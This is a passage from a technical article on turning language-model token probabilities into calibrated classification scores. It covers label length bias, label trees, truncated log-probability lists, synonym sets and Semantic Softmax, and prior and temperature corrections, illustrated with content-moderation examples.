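| First | safe | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| After "personal" | attack | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| After "personal" | data | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The two procedures then give these scores:

| Label | Product of raw probabilities | Normalised once | Renormalised at every token |
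|---|---|---|---|
| personal attack | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| personal data | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| safe | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

Normalising once makes "safe" the prediction, while renormalising at every token makes it "personal attack". The predictions differ because, after "personal", 0.60 of the probability falls on words that continue neither "personal" label. Normalising once leaves this loss in the scores of both labels. Renormalising at every token removes it by dividing both scores by 0.40, the probability that remains on label words. The score for "safe" doesn't change at this step because that label is already complete, so the odds of "personal attack" against "safe" rise by a factor of 2.5. The odds between the two "personal" labels stay at three to one. The two procedures would agree if the model were certain to finish every label it had begun.

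Each score correctly measures a different quantity. Normalising once gives the probability that the model writes a particular label, given that it writes one of the three. Renormalising at every token gives the frequency with which the model would write that label if software blocked every token that didn't continue one of the three labels.

The meaning of the lost words determines which of them is closer to the probability of the class. If the 0.60 probability after "personal" is on "insult" and "abuse", it belongs to "personal attack", and the correct score for "safe" is 0.33, as in the last column. If it is on "opinion", because the model classifies the comment as a harmless personal opinion, the correct score for "safe" is 0.73, and normalising once gives a closer score.

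One label may also be the beginning of another, as with "toxic" and "toxic threat". The product for "toxic" then includes the probability of every reply that continues with "threat". To separate the two labels, the program has to multiply that product by the probability that the reply ends after "toxic".

### The bias from label length

Every extra token multiplies a label's probability by a number below 1, so scoring whole labels tends to favour short ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this label length bias. When they had Llama 3.1 8B sort questions by topic without examples, it chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

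A common remedy is to take the nth root of the product for a label of n tokens, which gives the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In the example above, "personal attack" rises from 0.12 to 0.35, the square root of 0.12, while "safe" stays at 0.20. But the root favours labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. Suppose "Business & Finance" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99. The product is 0.0098, and its cube root is 0.21. The label would outscore a one-token label with a probability of 0.20, although the model is 20 times less likely to write it. In the topic test, taking the root made the model choose "Business & Finance" too often.

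Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore add a second step. They run the same prompt with inputs without content, such as an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum", and average the length-normalised probabilities for each label. They then divide the label's probability for the real input by this baseline. If "Business & Finance" scores 0.21 with a real question and 0.20 with an empty one, the quotient is 1.05. If a one-token label scores 0.20 with the real question and 0.10 with the empty one, its quotient is 2, so the method predicts that label.

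They tested this on eight datasets with five models, putting five solved examples in each prompt. The table shows macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight, for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Average of 8 datasets | AG News (4 classes) | Banking77 (77 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 54.2 | 83.8 | 37.8 |
| Length normalisation only | 54.7 | 85.3 | 36.3 |
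| Division by the baseline only | 15.4 | 84.0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 63.5 | 78.0 | 59.5 |

Length normalisation alone gave almost no improvement on average, and dividing by the baseline alone performed very badly. Without the root, long labels have such tiny baselines that dividing by them makes those labels score highest whatever the input is. With both steps, the average gain over the next-best method ranged from 6.9 to 8.8 points across the five models.

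The correction made results worse on AG News, a set of news stories, and on SST-5, a five-class sentiment task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute this to the examples in the prompt, which already showed the model every class in those two datasets. Apart from the examples, their prompts did not list the labels. There may be less bias to correct when a prompt names all the classes, as prompts in most moderation systems do.

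F1 depends only on which label is predicted. There is less evidence on calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two-step method had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, averaged over the datasets, but some of that improvement may come from better predictions.

### Label trees

A task with 77 labels would need 77 products for every input, many of which begin with the same tokens. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, avoid the repetition by arranging the labels in a tree, where each path from the root spells out one label. Their example has four labels for a bank:

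- card_arrived
- card_declined
- card_in_transit
- cash_transferred

The program first runs the model on the prompt and applies a softmax to the logits of "card" and "cash" alone. It then appends "card", runs the model again, and does the same for "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in". Only "_transit" can follow "card_in", and only "_transferred" can follow "cash", so each gets a probability of 1 without another run. Two runs are therefore enough for all four labels, and the scores always sum to 1.

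A label tree renormalises at every token, so it has the same weakness as that procedure. Suppose the model gives "cash" a high probability because "cash_withdrawal", which isn't on the list, is a likely output. If "cash_transferred" is the only permitted label that starts with "cash", the tree assigns it all of that probability, even if the model would almost never have written it. But a long label loses no probability at tokens with no permitted alternative, which removes much of the penalty on length.

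The resulting scores still need calibration. Dhar and colleagues tested models on eight tasks, some with 47 or 60 classes. With randomly chosen examples in the prompt and no correction, the average ECE was 25.7% for Phi-4-mini and 10.2% for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Adding up possible replies

As with single-token labels, none of these procedures suits a comment that breaks several rules. LLaMA Guard might answer such a comment with "unsafe" and the rule codes "S1, S3". The probability of "S3" when the model writes it depends on the "S1" before it, and a code that the model doesn't write has no such probability.

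Praharaj and Kasundra instead add up the probabilities of every reply that contains a given code. Suppose the model would write "S1" alone with probability 0.5, "S1, S3" with probability 0.3, and "S3" alone with probability 0.2. The score for S1 is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the score for S3 is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The scores can add up to more than 1, here 1.3, because both rules can apply at once.

There are too many possible replies to check every one, so the program searches only the likely ones. At each position it follows the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and it drops any path whose total probability falls below one in ten million. It also limits the length of the reply.

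With Llama Guard 3, the summed scores had an AUROC of 0.906 on a synthetic test set and 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Scoring each code by its probability at the point where the model wrote it gave 0.777 and 0.640. Part of the gain probably comes from giving a usable score to codes the model left out of its reply.

The synthetic set isn't typical moderation traffic. Each of its 2,300 texts breaks at least two or three rules, and language models checked the labels. The AUROC figures don't show whether the summed scores are calibrated. The search also takes many more steps than generating one reply, which Praharaj and Kasundra acknowledge could make it too slow for real-time use.

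### When the rival label is missing from the list

Summing over replies works best with access to the whole distribution, as does any method that needs the probability of a token the model didn't write. Commercial interfaces usually return only a short list of the most probable tokens at each position. OpenAI's returns at most 20, according to a note in the code of the AI SDK, a library for building AI applications.

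Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) encountered this limit in *MoVa* when they asked GPT-4o-mini whether texts involve moral themes such as fairness, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If both digits appeared in the top 20 tokens, they renormalised the two probabilities. If only the chosen digit appeared, they gave it a score of 1.0.

The missing digit isn't impossible, and its largest possible probability is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of the chosen label and K the length of the list. The missing label can't be more probable than any token on the list. So the missing label and the other K − 1 listed tokens share at most 1 − p between them, and the missing label has the smallest share. Its probability is therefore at most (1 − p) / K, which gives a lower limit for the renormalised score:

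score ≥ p / (p + (1 − p) / K).

| Probability of the chosen label | Lowest possible score, list of 20 | Lowest possible score, list of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.998 |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Even if nothing is known about p, a label missing from a list of 20 has a probability of at most 1/21, or 4.8%. Truncation therefore adds little overconfidence when the list is long and the chosen label is probable, but it can add much more when the list is short or the label mass is low.

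If the chosen label is wrong, an exact score of 1.0 gives an infinite cross-entropy penalty, whereas the penalty for a score of 0.97 would be about 3.5. All the cases scored at 1.0 also tie, so their scores can't be used to rank them.

Reporting a range is safer and needs only the list itself. The missing label's probability can't exceed the smallest probability on the list or the total probability left off it. Let u be the smaller of these two limits. If the listed label has probability p, its score lies between p / (p + u) and 1. If "toxic" has a probability of 0.60 and u is 0.001, the range is 0.998 to 1, so using either end introduces little error. If "toxic" has a probability of only 0.002 because the model is about to write a full sentence, the same u gives a range of 0.67 to 1. If neither label is on the list, the score could be anything from 0 to 1, so none should be reported.

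Chen and colleagues' worked example also shows how easily such rules go wrong. The model answers 0 for fairness with a probability of about 0.99, and they assume that 1 is missing from the list. They give the text a final fairness score of 1.0, but that score is meant to be the probability of the answer 1, so their own formula gives 0.

They also tried DeepSeek V3 through its official interface, which returned a log-probability of −9999 for every candidate token. The resulting scores were all exactly 0 or 1, but this complete polarisation gives no information about the model.

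### Which probabilities the software reports

Software can report probabilities before or after it masks tokens, and the label mass M can be recovered only from those reported before masking. Suppose a program allows the model to write only "toxic" or "safe", and their raw probabilities are 0.27 and 0.03. An interface that reports probabilities before masking returns those two numbers, which sum to M = 0.30. One that reports them after masking returns 0.90 and 0.10, which sum to 1 regardless of M.

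vLLM, a popular program for running open models, reports probabilities before masking by default. A reply in *How to get probs directly*, a thread on its forum, explains that it takes them from the model's raw output before any post-processing. Dhar and colleagues found the same in version 0.19.0, where restricting the permitted tokens affected the generated text but not the reported probabilities. They changed two lines of the source code to apply the mask first, because asking for a longer list slows vLLM down. Their change is efficient, but it removes the label mass from the output.

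vLLM also has an optional setting, "processed_logprobs", that reports values after masking and after every other adjustment used in sampling. One of these is the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.99. Another is top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens up to a chosen total. If "toxic" has 0.95 and the total is 0.9, "safe" disappears and "toxic" gets a reported probability of 1. Anyone who uses this setting for classification should therefore keep the temperature at 1 and switch off such filters.

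Commercial interfaces have largely stopped reporting probabilities for their newest models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for probabilities unless reasoning is switched off, which is possible with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Switching off reasoning may not be enough. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported that those earlier models returned an empty list whenever the reply had to follow a fixed format.

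In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that developers could see the probabilities of the chosen token and its main alternatives. By 2026, a developer, J_Kvt, was asking on Google's forum why the newest models no longer returned them. The reply, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, was that this is intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt said the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them.

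Anthropic doesn't return log-probabilities to developers who call Claude through OpenAI's client library. The Chinese edition of its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty. According to the English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, so a classifier that relies on log-probabilities may receive none and get no error message.

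If an interface returns probabilities, a short test can show whether they come from before or after masking. The test restricts the output to the two labels but uses a prompt that the model would normally answer with something else, such as a request for a recipe. If the two label probabilities add up to far less than 1, they come from before masking. If they add up to 1, they almost certainly come from after masking, and measuring the label mass requires a separate run without the restriction.

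## Adding up tokens with the same meaning

If the discarded probability holds evidence about the class, the direct remedy is to stop discarding it. Each class gets a set of tokens that express it, instead of a single label token. The program adds up the raw probabilities within each set and divides by the total over all the sets:

score(class) = Σ p(v) over the tokens in its set / Σ p(v) over the tokens in every set.

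In the made-up moderation example, the sums from earlier were 0.37 for the toxic class ("toxic" and "offensive") and 0.38 for the safe class ("safe", "fine" and "harmless"). Using these sums lowers the score for "toxic" from 0.90 to 0.49.

The sets cover 0.75 of the probability, compared with 0.30 for the labels alone. Depending on what the remaining 0.25 stands for, the score could lie anywhere from 0.37 to 0.62, a narrower range than the 0.27 to 0.97 for the labels alone.

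Wiegreffe and colleagues note that listing every token that expresses a class is rarely possible. Published methods differ mainly in how they choose the tokens for each class.

### Variants of one word

The safest sets contain only different spellings of the label. *TabSHAP* uses such sets with an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict income from census records and heart disease from medical records. It takes the ten most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of those that match each class ("Yes", "yes" and so on) and normalises the totals. If no variant of a class reaches the top ten, that class gets 0 and the other gets exactly 1. Truncated lists in commercial interfaces produce the same artificial certainty. The paper calls the result a "calibrated classification probability", but its experiments test which facts about a person drive the prediction and don't compare the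 scores with outcomes.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared two ways of splitting the space before an answer letter into tokens, using the MMLU exam questions. When the space and the letter formed one token, ECE was lower for most models, by a factor of up to four, and a different model had the highest accuracy. Moving the space also changes the model's input, so adding up the probabilities of both forms at one position wouldn't necessarily bring the same gain, but it does protect against reading only a form of the label that the model rarely produces.

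### Word lists

Larger sets date back to the fill-in-the-blank classifiers that preceded today's chat models. In *Knowledgeable Prompt-tuning*, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2021) used RoBERTa-large, a model that predicts missing words. They argued that a classifier that counts only "science" for the science class ignores other informative words, such as "physics" and "maths". For topics, they took related words from an online knowledge graph. For film and product reviews, they used existing lists of positive and negative words.

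The raw lists were noisy. The words for politics included "aristotle", and the words for a positive review included "absolutely". Hu and colleagues therefore ran the model on 200 unlabelled texts and used the results in three ways:

- They dropped words that the model almost never predicted.
- They dropped words whose probability tracked other class names more closely than their own. "Physiology", for example, comes from the science list but might be probable in texts about sport.
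- They divided each remaining word's probability by its average over the 200 texts, so that common words wouldn't dominate.

They then averaged the results within each set. The table shows the share of news stories that each version classified correctly, averaged over four prompts.

| Words per class | Corrections | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | none | 75.1% |
| Class name only | division by the average | 79.9% |
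| Word list | none | 55.5% |
| Word list | division by the average | 81.4% |
| Word list | all three | 84.8% |

An unfiltered word list did much worse than a single word. On film reviews, the full method reached 91.6% accuracy, but the class name alone matched it once its probability was divided by its average, so the list added nothing. Moderation with two classes is arguably closer to the film reviews than to the news topics. The experiments measured accuracy, not calibration, so they don't show whether longer lists make scores less overconfident.

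Researchers still build sets this way. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes a hate speech classifier that uses words suggested by a language model for each class. It keeps the words that are closely related to their own class and weakly related to the others. It also removes morphological variants of the class name, whereas TabSHAP's sets consist almost entirely of such variants.

### Neighbours found by embedding

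Word lists need an outside source, but a language model's own embeddings give a rough measure of which words are related. An embedding is the vector, or long list of numbers, that the model uses to represent a token. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In *Pre-trained Language Models Can be Fully Zero-Shot Learners*, Zhao, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) filled each class's set with the tokens nearest to the class name. Their method, NPPrompt, needs no labelled data, unlabelled texts or dictionary. In RoBERTa-large, the nearest neighbours of "sports" included "Sports" (0.77), "sport" (0.75) and "athletics" (0.65). Averaged over four datasets, NPPrompt's accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 82.7% for hand-made word sets. Zhao and colleagues reported the best result across different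 set sizes, which somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, although accuracy didn't vary much with set size for RoBERTa-large.

NPPrompt averages the logits in each set, giving closer neighbours more weight, instead of adding up their probabilities. On the news stories, working with logits did better for small sets, and working with probabilities did better for sets of more than 30 words. The choice can change the score considerably, as the moderation example shows if every word has equal weight:

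| Rule | Toxic class | Safe class | Score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label tokens only | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Sum of probabilities | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.185 | 0.127 | 0.59 |
| Average of logits | 2.80 | 2.27 | 0.63 |

Only the sum has a direct meaning as a probability. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it writes "fine" or "harmless" is the sum of their probabilities. An average falls whenever a set gains an improbable word, even if that word is a perfect synonym. Averaging can still be more accurate when the sets are noisy or very different in size, but it removes the reason to expect calibrated scores.

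### Semantic Softmax

Badhe and colleagues applied the same idea to current language models, with the specific aim of reducing overconfidence. Their method, Semantic Softmax, takes the 50 most probable next tokens and gives each a weight for each label. The weight of token v for label l is the amount by which their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold τ, or 0 if it doesn't:

w(v, l) = max(0, similarity(v, l) − τ).

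The similarity comes from the model's output embeddings, which are the vectors the model uses to compute logits. The score of a label is then its weighted sum, divided by the weighted sums of all the labels:

score(l) = Σ p(v) w(v, l) / Σ Σ p(v) w(v, k), where the sums run over the 50 tokens v and, in the denominator, the labels k as well.

Badhe and colleagues set τ to 0.8. A label has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its own weight is 0.2. A token with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.1, half the label's, and a token with a similarity of 0.79 doesn't count.

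Suppose "offensive" has a similarity of 0.90 to "toxic", "fine" and "harmless" each have a similarity of 0.85 to "safe", and all other similarities are below the threshold. The weighted sum is 0.27 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.064 for "toxic", and 0.03 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0235 for "safe". The score for "toxic" is 0.73, which is between the 0.90 from renormalising and the 0.49 from full sums.

The researchers tested the method on two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini. They used GoEmotions, which consists of 58,000 Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotion categories, and an ambiguous subset of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. Human annotators disagreed on the comments in this subset. The table shows each measure with plain renormalising and then with Semantic Softmax.

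| Model and dataset | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GoEmotions | 0.574 → 0.069 | 0.842 → 0.591 | 0.712 → 0.763 | 0.229 → 0.267 |
| Qwen, Civil Comments | 0.482 → 0.108 | 0.571 → 0.517 | 0.784 → 0.882 | 0.412 → 0.451 |
| Phi, Civil Comments | 0.395 → 0.092 | 0.542 → 0.498 | 0.812 → 0.835 | 0.421 → 0.451 |

On GoEmotions, Phi's ECE after the correction was 0.065. Its Brier score fell from 0.795 to 0.588, and its AUROC rose from 0.744 to 0.756.

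The scores for two individual comments also moved closer to the annotators' average ratings. Annotators gave "I would just mute this troll" an average toxicity of 0.700, and its score fell from 0.941 to 0.716. They rated a question about an elephant at 0.338, and its score rose from 0.053 to 0.207.

These are large improvements on every measure, and the method needs no training. Badhe and colleagues conclude that discarded synonyms are a primary source of overconfidence in such classifiers. Better scores alone are not enough to establish this, because scores can improve for other reasons.

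### What flattening alone would do

Anything that pulls extreme scores towards the middle will lower ECE if the classifier is often wrong. Qwen's renormalised scores on GoEmotions had an ECE of 0.574. Confidence can't exceed 1, so if these scores were overconfident throughout, as Badhe and colleagues describe them, accuracy can't have been above 0.43.

A classifier that is right 40% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.57, and the average squared gap between its confidence and the outcome is 0.565. Replacing every confidence with an arbitrary 0.5 lowers the ECE to 0.10 and the squared gap to 0.25, even though this involves no synonyms and the new confidences contain no information about individual cases.

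With a more accurate classifier, this trick would show up as a worse Brier score. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) replaced every confidence from an 85% accurate image classifier with the same number, the classifier's accuracy on separate data. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, left a higher ECE of 0.026 but improved the Brier score to 0.220. On a hard task with very overconfident scores, flattening the confidences can improve both measures, so the better Brier scores that Badhe and colleagues report don't rule it out.

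The Brier scores on Civil Comments are also rather poor. With two labels, a constant classifier score of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, or 0.50 if one adds up the squared errors of both labels. If the task had two labels, as the published toxicity scores suggest, Qwen's Brier score after correction (0.517) was worse than the constant's, and Phi's (0.498) was at best slightly better.

The experiment has no temperature-scaling baseline, but the 20 comments in the paper's appendix allow a rough comparison. The table shows how far, on average, each kind of score is from the human ratings.

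| Score | Average distance from human rating |
|---|---|
| Renormalised | 0.25 |
| Semantic Softmax | 0.10 |
| 0.60 for every comment | 0.10 |
| Renormalised, temperature of 3 | 0.08 |
| Renormalised, temperature of 4 | 0.06 |

The constant and the temperatures have an unfair advantage here because they suit these particular comments. Still, applying one number to every comment brought the scores closer to the human ratings than searching for synonyms did. Nearly all of the 20 ratings lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so moving an extreme score towards the middle almost always helps.

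The experiment also doesn't report label mass, which is the more serious omission. If the predictions had stayed the same, Qwen's average confidence on GoEmotions would have had to fall by at least 0.5 to produce the drop in ECE. Under the limit described earlier, synonyms could account for all of that fall only if the labels held no more than about half the probability on average, which is true of some prompts but not others. Adding up two or more numbers the program had already computed would have settled this.

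### Labels that vote for each other

Semantic Softmax can also flatten scores for a reason unrelated to discarded tokens. The formula compares every token, including the labels themselves, with every label. If two labels have similar enough embeddings, each adds to the other's score.

Suppose that "toxic" and "safe" have a similarity of 0.9 and hold all the probability, split 0.9 to 0.1. With the threshold at 0.8, each label has a weight of 0.2 for itself and 0.1 for its rival:

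toxic: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19

safe: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11.

The score for "toxic" is 0.19 / 0.30 = 0.63, and the score for "safe" is 0.37. The "toxic" score fell from 0.90 even though there was no discarded probability to recover. Even if the model gave "toxic" a probability of 1, the score would be 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

The ceiling can be lower with more labels. If three other labels each have a similarity of 0.9 to the label being scored, its score can't exceed 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40 unless other tokens add to it. That ceiling would remove most of the overconfidence of a classifier that is right 40% of the time. Badhe and colleagues chose GoEmotions partly because labels such as "admiration", "approval" and "pride" overlap heavily in meaning, which makes this leakage more likely. On Civil Comments, one of the 20 comments still has a score of 0.879, so the leakage there is probably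 weaker than in the two-label example.

The paper doesn't list the similarities between labels or the tokens that passed the threshold. A threshold of 0.8 is also stricter in some models than in others. In RoBERTa-large, no neighbour of "sports" would pass it, not even "Sports". Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, compared every pair of tokens in 13 older models. The average similarity was 0.02 in one version of RoBERTa and 0.53 in DistilBERT. A quarter of all pairs in DistilBERT were above 0.60, about the similarity of "business" and "corporate" in RoBERTa-large (0.58). Luisto measured input embeddings, whereas Semantic Softmax uses output embeddings, but the method will probably still need a new threshold when it is used with another model.

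### What happens when the neighbours drop out

Badhe and colleagues varied the threshold and the number of tokens K that the method considers. With K at 50, the results were:

| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.409 | 0.410 | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.436 | 0.436 |

Raising the threshold above 0.85 makes almost no difference, probably because only the labels themselves still exceed it. Each label then has the same weight, so the weights cancel and the formula reduces to ordinary renormalising over whichever labels are in the top K. The right-hand half of the table should therefore resemble the uncorrected results.

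With no neighbours, the ECE in the sensitivity test is between 0.18 and 0.20 for every K, well below the 0.395 to 0.574 for plain renormalising in the three comparisons tabulated earlier. The model and dataset for this test aren't named, but its F1 values are close to those for Civil Comments and far above those for GoEmotions. If it does use Civil Comments, then ECE fell from at least 0.395 to about 0.18 without any neighbours, and adding them accounts only for the smaller drop from 0.18 to 0.11. But the test may use a different sample of comments, since its result at the standard settings doesn't exactly match either model's main result. Without knowing where the numbers come from, we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to synonyms.

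The table also shows that the method needs some labelled data. Badhe and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.80 because it gave the lowest ECE, and computing ECE requires knowing the right answers. If they chose it on the same comments they used for the main results, the reported ECE is somewhat too low. Moving the threshold by 0.05 in either direction loses a large part of the gain.

Including the neighbours lowers F1 slightly at K = 50, from 0.436 to 0.433, but raises it at K = 1,000, from 0.389 to 0.432.

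### What flattening doesn't explain

Some of the results do point to information in the discarded tokens. With two labels, temperature scaling keeps the order of the cases, so it can't change AUROC. Leakage between two labels can't either, because it is the same in both directions and the score still rises steadily with the original one. Yet Qwen's AUROC on Civil Comments rose from 0.784 to 0.882, which is a big gain for a method that adds no training. (On GoEmotions, with 28 labels, leakage can change the order, so the gains in AUROC and F1 there are harder to interpret.)

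More direct evidence comes from the 20 comments, three of which had the same renormalised score, 0.910, but corrected scores of 0.762, 0.797 and 0.636. Any method that used only the original score would have given all three the same result. Two other comments went from above 0.5 to below it, from 0.664 to 0.452 and from 0.621 to 0.439. Flattening alone never takes a score across 0.5, so other tokens must have contributed. Annotators had rated both comments at 0.400, so those tokens moved the predictions in the right direction.

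Part of the gain in AUROC may come from rounding, though. All 18 renormalised scores above 0.5 in that list are multiples of 1/256, to the three decimals given, and the corrected scores show no such pattern. This suggests that the program stored the renormalised scores in a low-precision number format. That format rounds every score above about 0.998 to exactly 1, so a polarised classifier's most confident cases all tie, and ties lower AUROC if the model had ranked those cases well. Recomputing the baseline at full precision would show how much of the gain comes from rounding.

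Even perfect sets of synonyms would leave some overconfidence. If a model gives 0.80 to "toxic", 0.18 to "offensive" and 0.02 to "safe", adding up the synonyms raises the score slightly, from 0.976 to 0.98. Nakkiran and colleagues came close to testing this when they grouped whole answers by meaning, which discards no synonyms. Many instruction-tuned models were still overconfident. The questions were open-ended, so the result may not carry over exactly to classification, but it suggests that synonyms aren't the main problem in models that have had preference training.

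### Opposites, ambiguous words and lopsided sets

Embeddings are a risky way to find synonyms because they reflect the contexts words appear in, and opposites appear in much the same contexts. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) gives the example of "hot" and "cold", which both concern temperature. Such pairs often have high cosine similarity and fall into the same cluster of tokens.

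Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, measured cosine similarity between synonyms and between antonyms in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it distinguished the two poorly. The models do contain the distinction, since a simple classifier trained on Llama's internal activations recognised antonyms with up to 98% accuracy.

A stricter threshold may not keep opposites out of the same group. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun and Ezerceli (2026) built a thesaurus of 15 million Turkish terms and found that raising the threshold often failed to separate them. They trained a separate classifier to distinguish synonyms, antonyms and merely related words, and it reached a macro-F1 of 90%.

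This kind of mistake is easy to overlook in a moderation score. If "harmless" has a similarity of 0.85 to both "toxic" and "safe", Semantic Softmax adds the same amount to each, which pulls the score towards 0.5. A reader could take the score to mean that the comment was a doubtful case, when the model may have been quite sure it was harmless.

Answer letters are an even worse fit. *Probability Signature* (2025) found that the tokens "/a", "/b" and "/c" had very similar embeddings because the same characters tend to follow each of them. If the letters A to D are similar in the same way, each option would add weight to the others, even though their meanings are unrelated.

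Many words also have more than one meaning. "Fine" can be a verdict on a comment or a penalty, and "sick" can be praise. An embedding from the model's fixed table is the same in every context, so it can't distinguish between these meanings. Hu and colleagues' filter handles this better because it tests each word on real texts with the actual prompt.

Finally, the sets have to be about equally complete. They can differ in size, because a class with more synonyms should get the probability of all of them, but finding one class's synonyms and missing the other's distorts the score. In the moderation example, adding only "offensive" raises the score for "toxic" from 0.27 / 0.30 = 0.90 to 0.37 / 0.40 = 0.925. Although "offensive" is a correct synonym, adding it moves the score further from the 0.49 that complete sets give. A search for neighbours could easily produce such uneven sets, because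 English has many more words for kinds of abuse than for its absence.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better test would run the same models and prompts, store the full next-token distribution at full precision, and compute several scores from it:

| Score | What it adds to plain renormalising |
|---|---|
| Plain renormalising | nothing |
| Semantic Softmax over the label tokens only | leakage between labels |
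| Semantic Softmax with each token counted for its nearest label only | neighbours, without leakage |
| Sums over sets that people have checked | true synonyms |
| The same sums with meaningless tokens of similar probability | extra tokens, without their meaning |

The researchers would then fit a temperature to each score on one part of the labelled data and compare cross-entropy on the rest. This applies the same kind of correction for overly extreme scores to every method. If the checked sets still have lower cross-entropy than plain renormalising, the discarded synonyms carried information about the class. If the difference disappears, the checked sets helped mostly by flattening the scores.

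Grouping the comments by label mass would be an even simpler check on the same data. If synonyms are responsible for the improvement, nearly all of it should come from comments where the labels held little of the probability. If Semantic Softmax lowers the score of a comment with a label mass of 0.95 from 0.95 to 0.70, the discarded tokens can explain at most 0.05 of that drop, so at least 0.20 must come from the weights.

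## Recalibrating the scores and other sources of confidence

Temperature scaling can soften extreme scores without using any synonyms. It is one of several corrections that adjust only the renormalised scores and leave the discarded probability unchanged.

These corrections address two faults. A score has a lean if the model favours one label whatever the comment contains. It is too sharp if the logit differences are too large in both directions. With two labels, the score depends only on d, the logit of "toxic" minus the logit of "safe", and most of the corrections replace d with

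a × d + b.

The offset b corrects a bias toward one label, and the multiplier a corrects scores that are too extreme. The table uses an offset of −1 and a multiplier of 1/3 (a temperature of 3).

| d | Original score | Offset only | Temperature only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The offset barely changes the score of 0.993. The temperature lowers it to 0.84, but no temperature can lower the score of the comment with d = 1 below 0.5. None of these corrections changes AUROC.

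These adjustments need only the stored scores, not the raw logits or the label mass, because the logarithm of a renormalised score equals the label's logit minus a constant that is the same for every label. But if a program has rounded a score to exactly 1, the formulas can't adjust it, because the other label's score is then 0, which has no logarithm.

### Dividing by a prior

A user can estimate a lean without any labelled data by running the prompt on content-free inputs, as in the correction for label length. If "toxic" still gets a score of 0.75, that score is the model's prior for the label. The correction divides by the prior and multiplies by the share of cases that the user expects in each class:

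corrected score(l) = score(l) × expected share(l) / prior(l), rescaled so that the scores sum to 1.

Suppose a comment scores 0.90 for "toxic". Dividing gives 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2 for "toxic" and 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4 for "safe". The corrected score for "toxic" is then 0.75 if the classes are equally common, or 0.25 if only 10% of comments are toxic.

Published versions differ in how they estimate the prior. Contextual calibration (2021) uses content-free inputs, domain-context calibration uses random words from the texts being classified, and batch calibration averages the scores over a batch of real inputs. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows that all three amount to adding an offset to each label's logit.

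These methods usually treat the classes as equally common, which is risky in content moderation. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic and the model's average score for "toxic" is also 0.10, so the average needs no correction. Dividing each class's score by its average and renormalising would still raise a "toxic" score of 0.50 to 0.90.

In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) let the user supply the expected share of each class. They average the model's scores over unlabelled texts from the task, and an iterative version adjusts the offsets until each class's average corrected score equals its expected share. They show that supervised training of the offsets alone leads to the same condition, so fitting them requires the class shares but not the labels of individual texts. In their tests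 with GPT-2 XL on four datasets, a few dozen texts were enough.

Matching the averages doesn't correct scores that are too extreme. If half the comments are toxic, and a classifier scores half of them at 0.99 and the rest at 0.01, its average is correct. It could still be wrong about a quarter of the comments, with a confidence of 0.99 each time.

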